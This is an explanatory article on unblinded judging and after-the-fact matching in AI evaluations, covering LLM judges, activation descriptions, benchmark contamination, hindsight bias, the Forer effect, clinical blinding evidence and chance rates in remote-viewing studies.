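# Unblinded Judging and After-the-Fact Matching in AI Evaluations

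## What are unblinded judging and after-the-fact matching?

Unblinded judging and after-the-fact matching are two faults in the scoring of AI systems. Judging is unblinded when whoever scores an output has information that can sway the score, most often the right answer. After-the-fact (or post-hoc) matching happens when researchers decide what counts as a match between an output and the right answer only after they can see both. Either fault can give a good score to a system whose output carried little or no information. Free text is especially prone to both because a sentence can loosely fit an answer in many ways. Researchers collect free text when they ask a model to explain its decisions or train a second model to describe the first one's internal state. The word "blinding" comes from medicine, where researchers routinely hide the treatment from the people who assess patients.

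In an invented example, a team hides the word "ocean" and claims that its system can read it. The system writes "something vast, blue and calm". A judge (or rater), which can be a person or a language model, compares this line with the reference, here the word "ocean". If the judge decides that the two match, the team records a hit. A judge who knows the word will probably decide that they match, because oceans are vast, blue and sometimes calm, and hindsight makes the fit look closer than it is.

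A second judge could read the same line without knowing the word and choose from ten options, including "ocean", "sky", "desert", "lake" and "whale". "Sky" fits the line at least as well as "ocean", and "lake" is plausible too. The nine wrong words are decoys, which the team includes to measure how often a line like this matches something by accident. If the line carried no information, the judge would still pick "ocean" about one time in ten, which is the chance rate. One trial proves nothing with either judge. Over a hundred trials, though, the team can compare the second judge's correct picks with the roughly ten expected by chance, while it has no such baseline for the first judge, who knew the word.

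Real experiments come close to this. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of a small language model to play the word game Taboo, in which each copy gives hints about one secret word without saying it. They then passed the hints to a second model, which did not have the word, and it guessed the word correctly 54.5% of the time. Luck accounts for almost none of that, because the secret words came from a list of 1,000 common English nouns. Nobody had to decide whether a hint was close enough.

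### What a judge may know

A judge may know the answer, the source of the output, or the result the researchers hope for. In the invented case, the answer is "ocean", the source is the system rather than a random sentence generator, and the team hopes to show that the system works. A judge may not know one of these but still know the other two, so readers learn little from the word "blinded" alone.

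In clinical trials, blinding usually means hiding the source of a result, which is the treatment the participant received. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on reporting randomised trials, says that reports should state who did not know which treatment each participant received. It lists outcome assessors and data analysts as well as patients and carers. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* also gives a wider definition, under which blinding means withholding any information that could influence the results. This definition suits AI evaluation better because it also covers withholding the answer.

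Blinding judges to the hoped-for result is easy to overlook. *Biases in ecological research* treats blinding to the hypothesis as separate from blinding to the treatment. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) reports that observer bias is strongest when researchers expect a particular result, measure something subjective and have an incentive to confirm their prediction. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour, adds vaguely defined variables to these conditions. All four apply to a developer who decides whether a loosely worded line of prose counts as a hit for their own system.

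Recent AI evaluations differ in how much they withhold from judges. *VisionQ* (2026) tests how well AI judges compare images from rival computer-vision methods. Its answer key records which method the original paper claimed as the winner, often the paper's own. To check the key, two human raters answered 126 of the 309 questions without seeing the method names, the claims or the key, and could answer "cannot tell". *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, also calls its comparison blinded, but its judge sees the scoring rubric and lacks only the identities of the AI system and the human expert. Even hiding identities is hard. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of models on scientific requests, removed model names from everything the judges could see and withheld the cost per token because it reveals the vendor, but acknowledges that writing style can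 still hint at the model.

Two papers use "blind" in other senses, which invites confusion. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) calls a judge "blind" if it lacks the material the output had to respect, such as a source article or an instruction. In its example, a system told a user that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When given the passages, the same judge flagged the error, because one of them gave a price range per square foot. This kind of blindness deprives the judge of evidence and does not protect against bias. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses "blind" for a judge that does not see the answers from other people that the tested system saw before it replied. This design is still useful because the judges rate the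 same answer with and without that context, so any systematic difference comes from what the judge knows.

### Deciding late what counts as a match

Even when the judge is blinded, the matching rule can still be chosen after the fact. Suppose the ocean team strips all labels and mixes the system's lines with random ones, so that the judge cannot tell which is which, but reads the outputs before writing the judge's instruction. The line about something vast, blue and calm passes if the instruction is "count a line as a hit if two of its three adjectives fit", but fails if it is "count a line only if it names the thing or a synonym". Both rules are defensible. A looser rule also lets more random lines through, which the mixed-in lines would show, but a rule shaped around the system's own lines favours them, and the judge has no way to notice.

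In the Taboo experiment, the same guesses score 54.5%, 80% or 95%, depending on the scoring rule. The first figure is the share of individual guesses that were right. The second counts only the most frequent of ten guesses for each secret word, and the third counts a word as correct if any of the ten guesses is right. Cywiński and colleagues report all three and treat 95% as their main result, arguing that a person can check a short list of candidates. A team could compute all three and report only the 95% without making a false statement.

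Researchers guard against this with pre-registration, which means recording and dating their hypotheses, scoring rules and analysis before they see the results. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) argues that language-model research needs pre-registration more than most fields do because its criteria are mostly sentences, which are easy to reword, so the researchers locked the whole specification before they produced any data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template that also covers the treatment of refused or malformed responses and the history of the experiment, including how many prompts the researchers tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol on 25 March 2026 and then ran it on six models released after that date.

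Setting a matching rule before a test keeps researchers from fitting it to the results, but the rule can still be a bad one. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper on conflicting knowledge in language models, describes freezing the system, scorer and hypotheses before each test. Its authors later found that their first matching rule was too lenient, and they discarded the numbers scored with it, one of which supported their hypothesis and one of which did not.

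### When the judge needs the answer, and when the answer spoils the test

Hiding the reference from judges would be wrong for a large share of AI evaluation, because the word "judging" covers two different questions.

Correctness grading means judging whether an output is right. Language models now do much of this grading, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the procedure as *v* = LLM(*q*, *r*, *c*). The model receives a question *q*, a reference answer *r* and a candidate answer *c*, and returns a verdict *v*. Verdicts tend to be worse without *r*. Across 11 LLM judges, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 79.1% for its best method with a reference and 72.3% for a standard method without one. Two older methods that also used a reference reached only 74.0% and 74.8%, so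 much of the gain depends on how the prompt uses the reference.

A reference can also mislead a grader, mostly by being too narrow. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers as right or wrong against references produced 5 errors that were too lenient and 66 that were too strict, mostly where the references were incomplete. News summaries are even harder to grade against a reference because they can be good in many different ways. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge with a correct reference summary and no source article did no better than a judge with neither. A reference also doesn't settle questions beyond the one it answers. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports that two LLM judges from different companies, grading scientific agents with the reference in hand, agreed perfectly on whether the answers were correct (a kappa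 of 1.00, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but less well on whether the agent's own analysis supported them (0.74).

Medical researchers decide what people can see based on their role. *Development and evaluation of multimodal AI for diagnosis and triage*, a protocol for testing an AI system on eye diseases, lets graders of the system's output see the reference diagnosis. The people who establish that diagnosis do not see the output, so it cannot influence them.

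A blind identification test instead measures whether the output carries information about the reference. The judge gets the output and a set of options, and has to pick one. Showing the judge the reference invalidates the test, because a judge who already knows the word is "ocean" can pick it even when the output is blank. Correctness grading can test the claim that a system read a hidden word as long as the system answers with a single word, because "ocean" is right and "desert" is wrong. An answer like "something vast, blue and calm" is not plainly right or wrong, so the judge has to assess whether it points to "ocean" more than to other things, which is impossible for a judge who has only considered "ocean".

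An unblinded judge measures how well the line reads beside the answer, which research on explanations of model behaviour calls plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the same distinction and still calls faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly.

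The distinction matters most for descriptions of activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer and position. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn an activation into English and a second to turn the English back into an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives the example description "the model is processing text". This is true of every activation, so a correctness grader has to pass it, but it scores at chance in an identification test.

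Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can single out an activation, and so pass an identification test, while still describing it wrongly. The choice of decoys can reveal such errors. Denamganaï used the second model of such a pair as a generous stand-in for a human reader, because it could compare each description with the real activation. True descriptions beat descriptions of unrelated activations in all 320 comparisons. Against descriptions with a single falsified claim, they won 60.2% of the time in a sample of 35, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is too close to the 50% expected by chance to count as success. The result comes from a draft about one released model, but it shows how far a score can depend on the decoys.

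*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks the descriptions added nothing to what the describing model could get from the input text. Such a description may well let a blind judge pick the right option, but that would not be evidence that the description came from reading an activation.

### Benchmark contamination

Contamination also inflates scores, but there the model has seen the answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) defines it as the appearance of test examples, or their paraphrases or translations, in the training data, whether through copied files, published solutions or deliberate inclusion. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions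 of six entire benchmarks. The first copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the second 53.3%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so the leaked questions produced more than half the gain that came from using eighty times as much clean data.

Blinding the judge does not solve this problem. If the team's word list had been in the ocean system's training data, the system might simply write "ocean", and a blinded judge would still pick the right word out of ten. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found this problem with an AI agent that explains what the parts of a language model do. Their LLM judge had to match each of the agent's explanations to one that human researchers had published for the same task, and the agent looked competitive. But the agent's underlying model showed signs of having memorised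 the published findings for at least one of the six tasks, so a correct match there did not show whether the agent had worked out the explanation or recalled it.

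## Why does knowing the answer raise a judge's score, and by how much?

An answer can also leak to the judge rather than the model, and psychologists studied how this affects people long before language models existed. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. The curse of knowledge is the tendency to overestimate how much others will understand from a message whose meaning you already know. The Forer effect, or Barnum effect, is the tendency to believe that a vague description fits you accurately. Honest judges make all of these errors, so a team cannot avoid them by choosing conscientious people. Medical researchers have tried to measure how much unblinded assessors shift the results of real studies, and their estimates conflict.

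### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students 150-word accounts of events that they were unlikely to know, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence stating how the event had ended, and Fischhoff gave each of these groups a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given what the passage said. For the Gurka war, five groups of 20 students gave these average estimates:

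| Outcome | Students who heard no outcome | Students who heard that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures on the right add up to 171%, although everyone had read the same account and only one of the outcomes can have happened. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four outcomes each. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. The estimated odds of a reported outcome about doubled, and they rose most for the outcomes that students had least expected.

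The outcome students believed also affected which details they thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, they rated the relevance of a remark that British officers had learned caution only after heavy setbacks. The average rating was 4.28 among students who heard no outcome, 5.78 among those who believed the British had won, and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkas had won.

A judge who knows that the hidden word is "ocean" can focus on "vast" and "blue" in the description "something vast, blue and calm" and overlook "calm", which suits a lake at least as well. A judge who believed that the word was "sky" would also find support in that description. A team could check for this by copying Fischhoff's design, giving some judges a false reference and counting how often they still report a match.

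Fischhoff considered whether the students had properly learned something from the outcome. Someone who hears that the Gurkas won may reasonably conclude that mountain warfare favours defenders. Fischhoff doubted that this explained the results, but admitted that nobody can assign a correct probability to a unique event. Even if the students did learn properly, the same kind of learning would be a problem in grading an AI output. The grader wants to know what the output conveys by itself, and anything learned from the reference did not come from the output.

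Asking judges to disregard the answer barely helps. In Fischhoff's second experiment, 80 students read an account that included the outcome and tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points, not significantly less than the original 10.8. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might help. An instruction such as "do not let the reference influence you" is therefore a poor substitute for withholding the reference.

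FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures for this second experiment. The success is by Chen and colleagues (2021), who tested 890 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.60, where *d* is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians in a pre-registered replication, and an exploratory analysis of all their comparisons gave only *d* = 0.12. The other failure is by Pinto (2024), whose summary is worded so similarly that the two may describe the same sample. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on reactions to research findings. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists that replication as a success, with 608 people and *d* = 0.40.

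The wider literature supports a real but modest effect. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, reported a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35, and called the effect small. They also estimated that the share of people who would decide differently because of it ranged from zero to a maximum of between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned about. For a judge who can only answer "match" or "no match", the share of changed decisions matters more than the average shift, and that share depends on how many outputs are close to the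 threshold between the two answers.

### The curse of knowledge

Hindsight bias distorts how well an answer seems to fit. People make a related mistake when they estimate what someone else would understand. For her doctoral dissertation, Newton (1990) asked people to tap the rhythm of a popular tune and estimate how likely a listener was to recognise it. Their estimates were far too high. The usual figures come from retellings, which differ slightly. *Things of Interest and Fascination* (2006), a blog that quotes an article about the study, reports that tappers estimated about 50% and listeners recognised 3%. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* reports that listeners recognised three of 120 tunes (2.5%), while the tappers' estimate would have implied about sixty.

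The usual explanation is that the tapper hears the melody in their head while tapping, but the listener hears only knocks. The tapper knows that the listener can't hear the melody but finds it hard to imagine the knocks without it.

A developer who already knows the hidden word, reads "something vast, blue and calm" and decides that anyone would think of the ocean is in the tapper's position. Some judges are told to decide whether "a reasonable reader" would take the output to mean the same as the reference. This invites the same mistake, because a judge who has seen the reference must guess how someone who hasn't would read the output. In a similar task, Fischhoff's third experiment, students who knew an outcome guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know it, had answered. Their guesses gave the reported outcome 8.7 points more than guesses by students who had not heard it.

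Newton's gap can't be used to estimate the size of the error in AI grading. Tapping removes the pitch of every note, whereas an English sentence usually keeps much of its meaning, and tappers were judging their own performance rather than somebody else's text. Her method carries over better. She could measure how clear the tapping was by counting how many listeners named the tune, so she did not have to rely on the tappers' opinion.

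### Descriptions that fit anyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes meeting a night-club graphologist, who read people's characters from their handwriting. The graphologist claimed that his clients' agreement with his readings proved the method was scientific. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement without looking at the handwriting, and then demonstrated this on his introductory psychology class.

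The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, ambitions and ideal person. A week later each received a typed personality sketch with their own name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as that the reader tends to be self-critical and sometimes doubts past decisions. Forer took most of them from a newsstand astrology book. Before learning of the trick, the students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their personality. Sixteen gave it a 5 and eighteen a 4, for an overall average of 4.26. They accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements on average.

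Most of the students were right about the individual statements. Thirty-eight of the 39 agreed that they tend to be self-critical, and very likely they do. Forer argued that a statement can be true of a person without distinguishing them from anyone else, just as having two eyes does not distinguish one vertebrate from another. Each student saw only their own sketch and compared it only with their own character, so they could not notice that it fitted their neighbours equally well.

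The equivalent error in AI evaluation is to check a description only against the case it is supposed to describe. "The model is processing text", the example from the previous section, would pass this check for any prompt, but less obvious statements do more damage. A judge may well accept "the model is weighing several possible continuations and attending to the tone of the request" as a good account of what a model did with one prompt, even though it would sound equally good for thousands of others.

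The students' approval of the sketch also carried over to the questionnaire. They rated the questionnaire 4.31 on average as a tool for revealing personality, with only one rating below 4, and these ratings were not significantly related to how many statements a student had accepted. The most sceptical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. A team makes the same inference when it reads a few convincing descriptions and concludes that its method for reading a model's internal state works.

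Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the whole sketch higher, but some called it perfect after accepting only eight. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than ratings of individual statements. For the same reason, graders of AI outputs can split a description into separate claims and rate each one, although they will still accept vague claims, as the students here accepted 10.2 out of 13 on average.

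Forer's experiment is limited as a measurement, both because the students were rating a test their own lecturer had designed and because no group received genuinely individual sketches. Without such a group, we can't tell how much higher a real portrait would have scored than the fake one. But the basic result has held up. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) describes an online version with 2,269 psychology students, of whom 85% rated a fake test's effectiveness above the neutral point and 77% were willing to use it in their future work.

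Forer proposed testing whether predictions differentiate between people. Psychologists already had a way to do this, by seeing whether judges could match descriptions to the right individuals. According to Forer, such tests had given fairly good support to trained clinicians who interpreted personality tests, but not to a graphologist's claims. The blind identification tests in AI research use the same logic.

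### What unblinded assessors do to medical and biological results

These experiments show that the errors exist, but not how much they change the conclusions of a real study. The most direct evidence on that comes from clinical trials that used two kinds of assessor. One knew which treatment each patient had received, the other did not, and both assessed the same outcome in the same trial. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials of this kind in several studies, including one in the *BMJ* in 2012 on yes-or-no outcomes and one in *CMAJ* in 2013 on measurement scales. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on how trial design affects results, gives these estimates for subjective outcomes:

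| Type of outcome | Unblinded compared with blinded assessment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Ratio of odds ratios 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Score on a scale | Difference of −0.23 standard deviations | −0.40 to −0.06 |
| Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, so a value below 1 means that the treatment seems to help. The 0.64 in the table means that the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was on average 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors, which is why unblinded assessors are often said to exaggerate odds ratios by 36%. Suppose that half the untreated patients do badly and that a treatment truly reduces this to 44%, an odds ratio of about 0.8. Multiplying by 0.64 gives about 0.51, so the treatment seems to reduce the share to 34%, an improvement of 16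 percentage points instead of 6.

The interval for this estimate is 0.43 to 0.96, so the true exaggeration could be between 4% and 57%. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* puts the average exaggeration at 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. These percentages are not on the same scale. For example, a shift of 0.23 standard deviations is a large fraction of a weak treatment's effect but a small fraction of a strong one's.

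The effect can be even larger when patients rate their own condition. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its benefits by 0.56 standard deviations. That figure includes real changes as well as biased reporting, because people who expect to feel better sometimes do. A judge's expectations don't change an AI system's output, so the estimates for outside assessors are the closer comparison.

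Biologists have found similar patterns with weaker methods. Holman and colleagues text-mined the life-science literature and found that blind protocols were uncommon, and that studies without them tended to report larger effects and more significant *p*-values. *Reporting animal research*, a guide to the ARRIVE guidelines for experiments on animals, notes that biologists have little direct evidence on blinding alone. It cites inflation of as much as 30% to 45% in studies that lack safeguards such as randomisation and blinding, but this figure does not isolate the effect of any one safeguard. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* cites several psychological studies in which two-thirds of recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, compared with the half or so expected from careless but neutral observers.

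### The MetaBLIND dispute

MetaBLIND, a large study by Moustgaard and colleagues in the *BMJ* in 2020, compared trials with and without blinding and found no average difference in their estimates of treatment effects. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, the review that supplied the table above, combined four studies that had compared blinded trials with others. The pooled ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.13, where a ratio of 1 means no difference.

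Other comparisons between trials do find a difference. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* covers 224 trials in oral health. Trials that did not blind both patients and assessors reported effects that were larger by 0.19 (interval 0.06 to 0.32), but this result cannot separate the effect of blinding patients from that of blinding assessors. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, analysed 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes and 1,571 with scales. It concluded from low-certainty evidence that trials without blinded assessors "may" overestimate benefits. From comparisons within the same trial, it concluded that unblinded assessors "probably" overestimate them, with moderate certainty for yes-or-no outcomes.

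The two methods can disagree because they hold different things constant. Within one trial, the blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same treatment in the same patients, so they differ mainly in what they know. Separate trials can also differ in size, quality of randomisation, severity of disease and how strictly they define recovery. If the unblinded trials test weaker treatments or define recovery more cautiously, this can mask the inflation caused by their assessors. The opposite differences can make blinding look more important than it is.

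Comparisons between trials also dilute the effect. The four studies behind the ratio of 1.01 mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, on which an assessor's hopes have little influence. They also grouped trials with unblinded assessors together with trials whose reports did not make blinding clear, some of which had probably used it. Suppose that unblinded assessors produce a ratio of 0.64, but only in the third of unblinded trials where the outcome is subjective and the assessor hopes for a result. The average ratio would then be about 0.86. If half the trials in the unblinded group had actually used blinding, it would be about 0.93, well within the interval the four studies reported.

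Dilution cannot fully explain this, because *The impact of blinding on trial results* found much the same pattern, still with low certainty, when it looked only at subjective outcomes. Comparisons within trials also have weaknesses. Few such comparisons exist, so their intervals are wide. Researchers may be more likely to pay for a second, blinded assessor when they already suspect bias, in which case the collected trials exaggerate the usual problem. The unblinded assessor may also be the patient's own doctor, who differs from an outside assessor in other ways besides knowing the treatment.

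The null results show that a reader cannot correct for unblinded assessors in a published trial by subtracting 36%. They are much weaker evidence about whether an assessor's knowledge changes a judgement, because comparing whole trials does not isolate that effect. Comparisons within trials are better evidence for deciding how to score a set of outputs, even though they rest on fewer cases.

### Applying these findings to AI grading

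In both medicine and AI evaluation, knowing the answer can bias a judge more when the judgment involves more discretion. An assessor recording whether a patient is alive has almost no room for bias, while one deciding whether a wound looks "much improved" has plenty. An AI judge scoring free text has similar room for bias, so a team that can blind only part of an evaluation should start with explanations, activation descriptions and self-reports.

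The medical percentages do not transfer to judges who have seen the answer, because clinical assessors knew the treatment and there was usually no hidden answer for them to know. Their inflated scores are evidence about the effect of knowing the source. The experiments by Fischhoff and Newton do provide evidence about the effect of knowing the answer, but none of these studies measured how often a person who has seen a reference accepts a loosely worded output as a match.

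AI evaluations can also be more vulnerable to a generous judge than clinical trials are. A trial compares two groups, so an assessor who is equally generous to both does relatively little harm. Bias enters mainly when the assessor favors the treated group. Many AI evaluations report a single figure, such as the share of descriptions that match the reference, with no comparison group. A judge who is generous to everyone will then inflate the result, even without favoring the system.

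Only direct tests can show whether a language model used as a judge has hindsight bias. We can't infer it from experiments on students, or rule it out because the model has no career to protect. LLM judges do make the best medical design much easier to copy. A clinical trial needs a second assessor, who may differ from the first in skill or temperament, because a person who has read the reference can't unread it. A team can run the same LLM judge twice on the same output, once with the reference in the prompt and once in a fresh session without it. If the rest of the prompt stays the same and the team repeats the runs to average out random variation, any remaining difference comes from the reference. In correctness grading, some of that difference will be a real gain in accuracy, so the team still needs cases where it knows the right verdict to distinguish that gain from inflated scores.

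## How many matches would chance produce?

Some outputs match their references by luck, whoever judges them. For long free-text outputs, the rate of these accidental matches can be very high.

### Many claims, many chances

Suppose that an output makes *k* claims about a hidden reference and that each claim has probability *p* of fitting it by luck. One claim misses with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one fits is

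1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each of eight claims has a 10% chance of fitting by luck, the chance that at least one fits is 57%. If the team can produce three outputs and report the best, it has 24 claims to draw on, and the chance rises to 92%. Requiring at least three of the eight claims to fit lowers the chance to 4%, or 11% with the best of three outputs.

The formula holds only if the claims are independent, meaning that whether one fits doesn't affect whether the others do. Claims in ordinary prose often overlap, as with "vast" and "deep", which tend to fit the same things. If all eight claims always fit or failed together, the chance of at least one fit would be 10%. If no two could fit at once, as when a system names eight different words from a list of ten, it would be 80%.

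When claims overlap, fewer outputs contain an accidental hit, but the hits look more impressive because several claims tend to fit at once. If each of eight claims has a one-in-ten chance of fitting, all eight would fit by luck once in 100 million outputs if they were independent, but once in ten if they always fit or failed together. A reader who counts the fitting details in a striking output can therefore badly overrate it.

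### Aligning labels after the fact

A team can also inflate agreement by choosing how to match an output to its reference. Suppose a system sorts four items into two pairs, and the reference pairs are A with B and C with D. The system's pairs have no names, so the team matches them to the reference pairs in whichever way gives the higher score.

Four items can form two pairs in three ways. The correct split scores 100%. The other two splits each separate both true pairs, so they score 50% however the team assigns the labels. A system that splits the items at random therefore averages (100% + 50% + 50%) / 3, or two-thirds. If the team had fixed the labels in advance, the average would be one-half, because half the time the correct split would have its labels swapped and score zero.

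The gap between chance scores with the best alignment and with fixed labels widens with more groups. When six items are split at random into three pairs, agreement with a reference set of three pairs averages 60% after the best alignment and 33% with fixed labels. If every item has its own group, the best alignment always scores 100%. Researchers face this problem when they compare an AI agent's grouping of a model's components with a published one.

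Aligning the labels is reasonable when the group names are arbitrary, but the team then has to compare the score with the scores of random groupings under the same procedure. In the four-item case, an average of 80% over many trials would be only 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### Fixed options and shuffled references

The simplest remedy is for the team to fix the answer options before the system produces anything, as in the ten-word test in the ocean example. If the team also draws the right answer at random, the judge's habits cannot raise the chance rate. With ten words, a judge who always answers "ocean" would still be right 10% of the time on average.

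In a test of 20 such trials, luck yields two hits on average. The probability of exactly *h* hits is C(20, *h*) × 0.1^*h* × 0.9^(20 − *h*), where C(20, *h*) is the number of ways to choose which *h* trials succeed. Adding up the probabilities from a given score upwards shows how often luck does at least that well:

| Hits in 20 trials | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 61% |
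| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4.3% |
| 6 | 1.1% |

Six hits would be fairly good evidence that the outputs carried information. The evidence would be weaker if the team had tested five versions of its system and reported the best, because at least one of five useless versions would reach six hits 5.5% of the time. A short test also misses weak effects. If the outputs raised the judge's success rate to 20%, the judge would still get fewer than five hits 63% of the time.

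The decoys have to seem as plausible as the right answer to a judge who hasn't read the output. If the answer is a noun and the nine decoys are verbs, a judge who notices this can pick the answer without using the output. One way to avoid this problem is to use the references from other trials as decoys.

A permutation test extends this idea to scoring rules too complicated for a formula. The team scores each output against its own reference and adds up the scores. It then shuffles the references, so that most outputs are paired with the wrong one, and scores everything again. If it does this 999 times and four of the shuffled totals equal or exceed the real total, the *p*-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.5%. The 1 is added to both numbers because the real pairing counts as one of the possible arrangements.

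Any choice that could have raised the real score, such as picking the best of three outputs or aligning labels, must apply to the shuffled scores too. Vague statements then give no advantage, because they fit the wrong references just as well. Overlapping claims don't distort the test either, because shuffling keeps each output whole. The judge must not know which pairings are real, and the test needs enough cases. Four outputs allow only 24 arrangements, so even a perfect score cannot give a *p*-value below about 4%.

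### Remote viewing

Researchers studying the paranormal used many of these methods in the 1970s, and their experience shows what can still go wrong. The physicists Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, claimed that people could perceive distant places by mental effort alone, which they called remote viewing. In the procedure they describe in *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances* (1976), a team drove to a site drawn at random from more than 100, while the subject stayed at SRI with an experimenter who also did not know the site. The subject described any impressions into a tape recorder and could make drawings. This is a free-response test because the subject can say anything instead of choosing from a list.

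Afterwards the team took the subject to the site to see how well the description fitted, and this comparison was very persuasive. In *Remote Viewing Revisited* (1982), the psychologist Marks attacks the research but admits that he found the experience compelling and at times eerie. The National Academies' *Paranormal Phenomena*, an evidence review written for the US military, concludes that such resemblances, however dramatic, carry no scientific weight because nobody can work out how likely they were to occur by chance.

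Puthoff and Targ therefore added a blinded ranking. Their first subject, a former police commissioner named Pat Price, described nine sites. A judge visited each site and ranked all nine transcripts against it from best match (1) to worst (9), so the transcripts for the other eight sites served as decoys. With random ranking, the ranks of the nine correct transcripts would add up to 45 on average. Price's added up to 16, with seven of the nine ranked first.

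Puthoff and Targ calculated the probability by treating the nine ranks as independent, like rolls of nine nine-sided dice. Of the 387 million possible results, 11,440 add up to 16 or less, which gives a probability of about 3 in 100,000. But a judge who has already assigned a transcript to one site may be reluctant to use it for another, which makes the rankings dependent. The effect is easier to see by counting only first places. By chance, a judge would rank the correct transcript first at seven or more sites about 6 times in a million if choosing afresh at each site, and about 100 times in a million if using each transcript exactly once. Both probabilities are small enough to rule out luck, so something helped the judge match the transcripts.

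### Shared targets and favourite answers

A calculation based on fixed options can mislead if it treats many guesses about one target as independent trials. Marks describes an experiment in which 36 people tried to sense a single hidden site, a play area, and 20 of them then picked it out of six options. If the 36 choices were independent trials, chance would produce 20 or more hits in about one in eight million such experiments. But the experimenters had drawn only one target. If something had already inclined the group towards the play area, such as the way an experimenter described the options, the draw had a one in six chance of matching that preference. An AI team makes the same mistake if it counts 100 outputs about one hidden word as 100 trials.

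*Remote Viewing Experiments through Computer Conferencing* (Vallee, Hastings and Askevold, 1976) describes the other experiment, in which participants across North America typed descriptions of a hidden mineral sample. Five judges compared each description with ten samples, and the correct sample had the best combined score in 8 of 33 cases, against 3.3 expected by chance. The paper gives the probability as less than 1 in 100. That fits the chance of exactly eight matches, but the relevant figure is the chance of eight or more, which is 1.4%.

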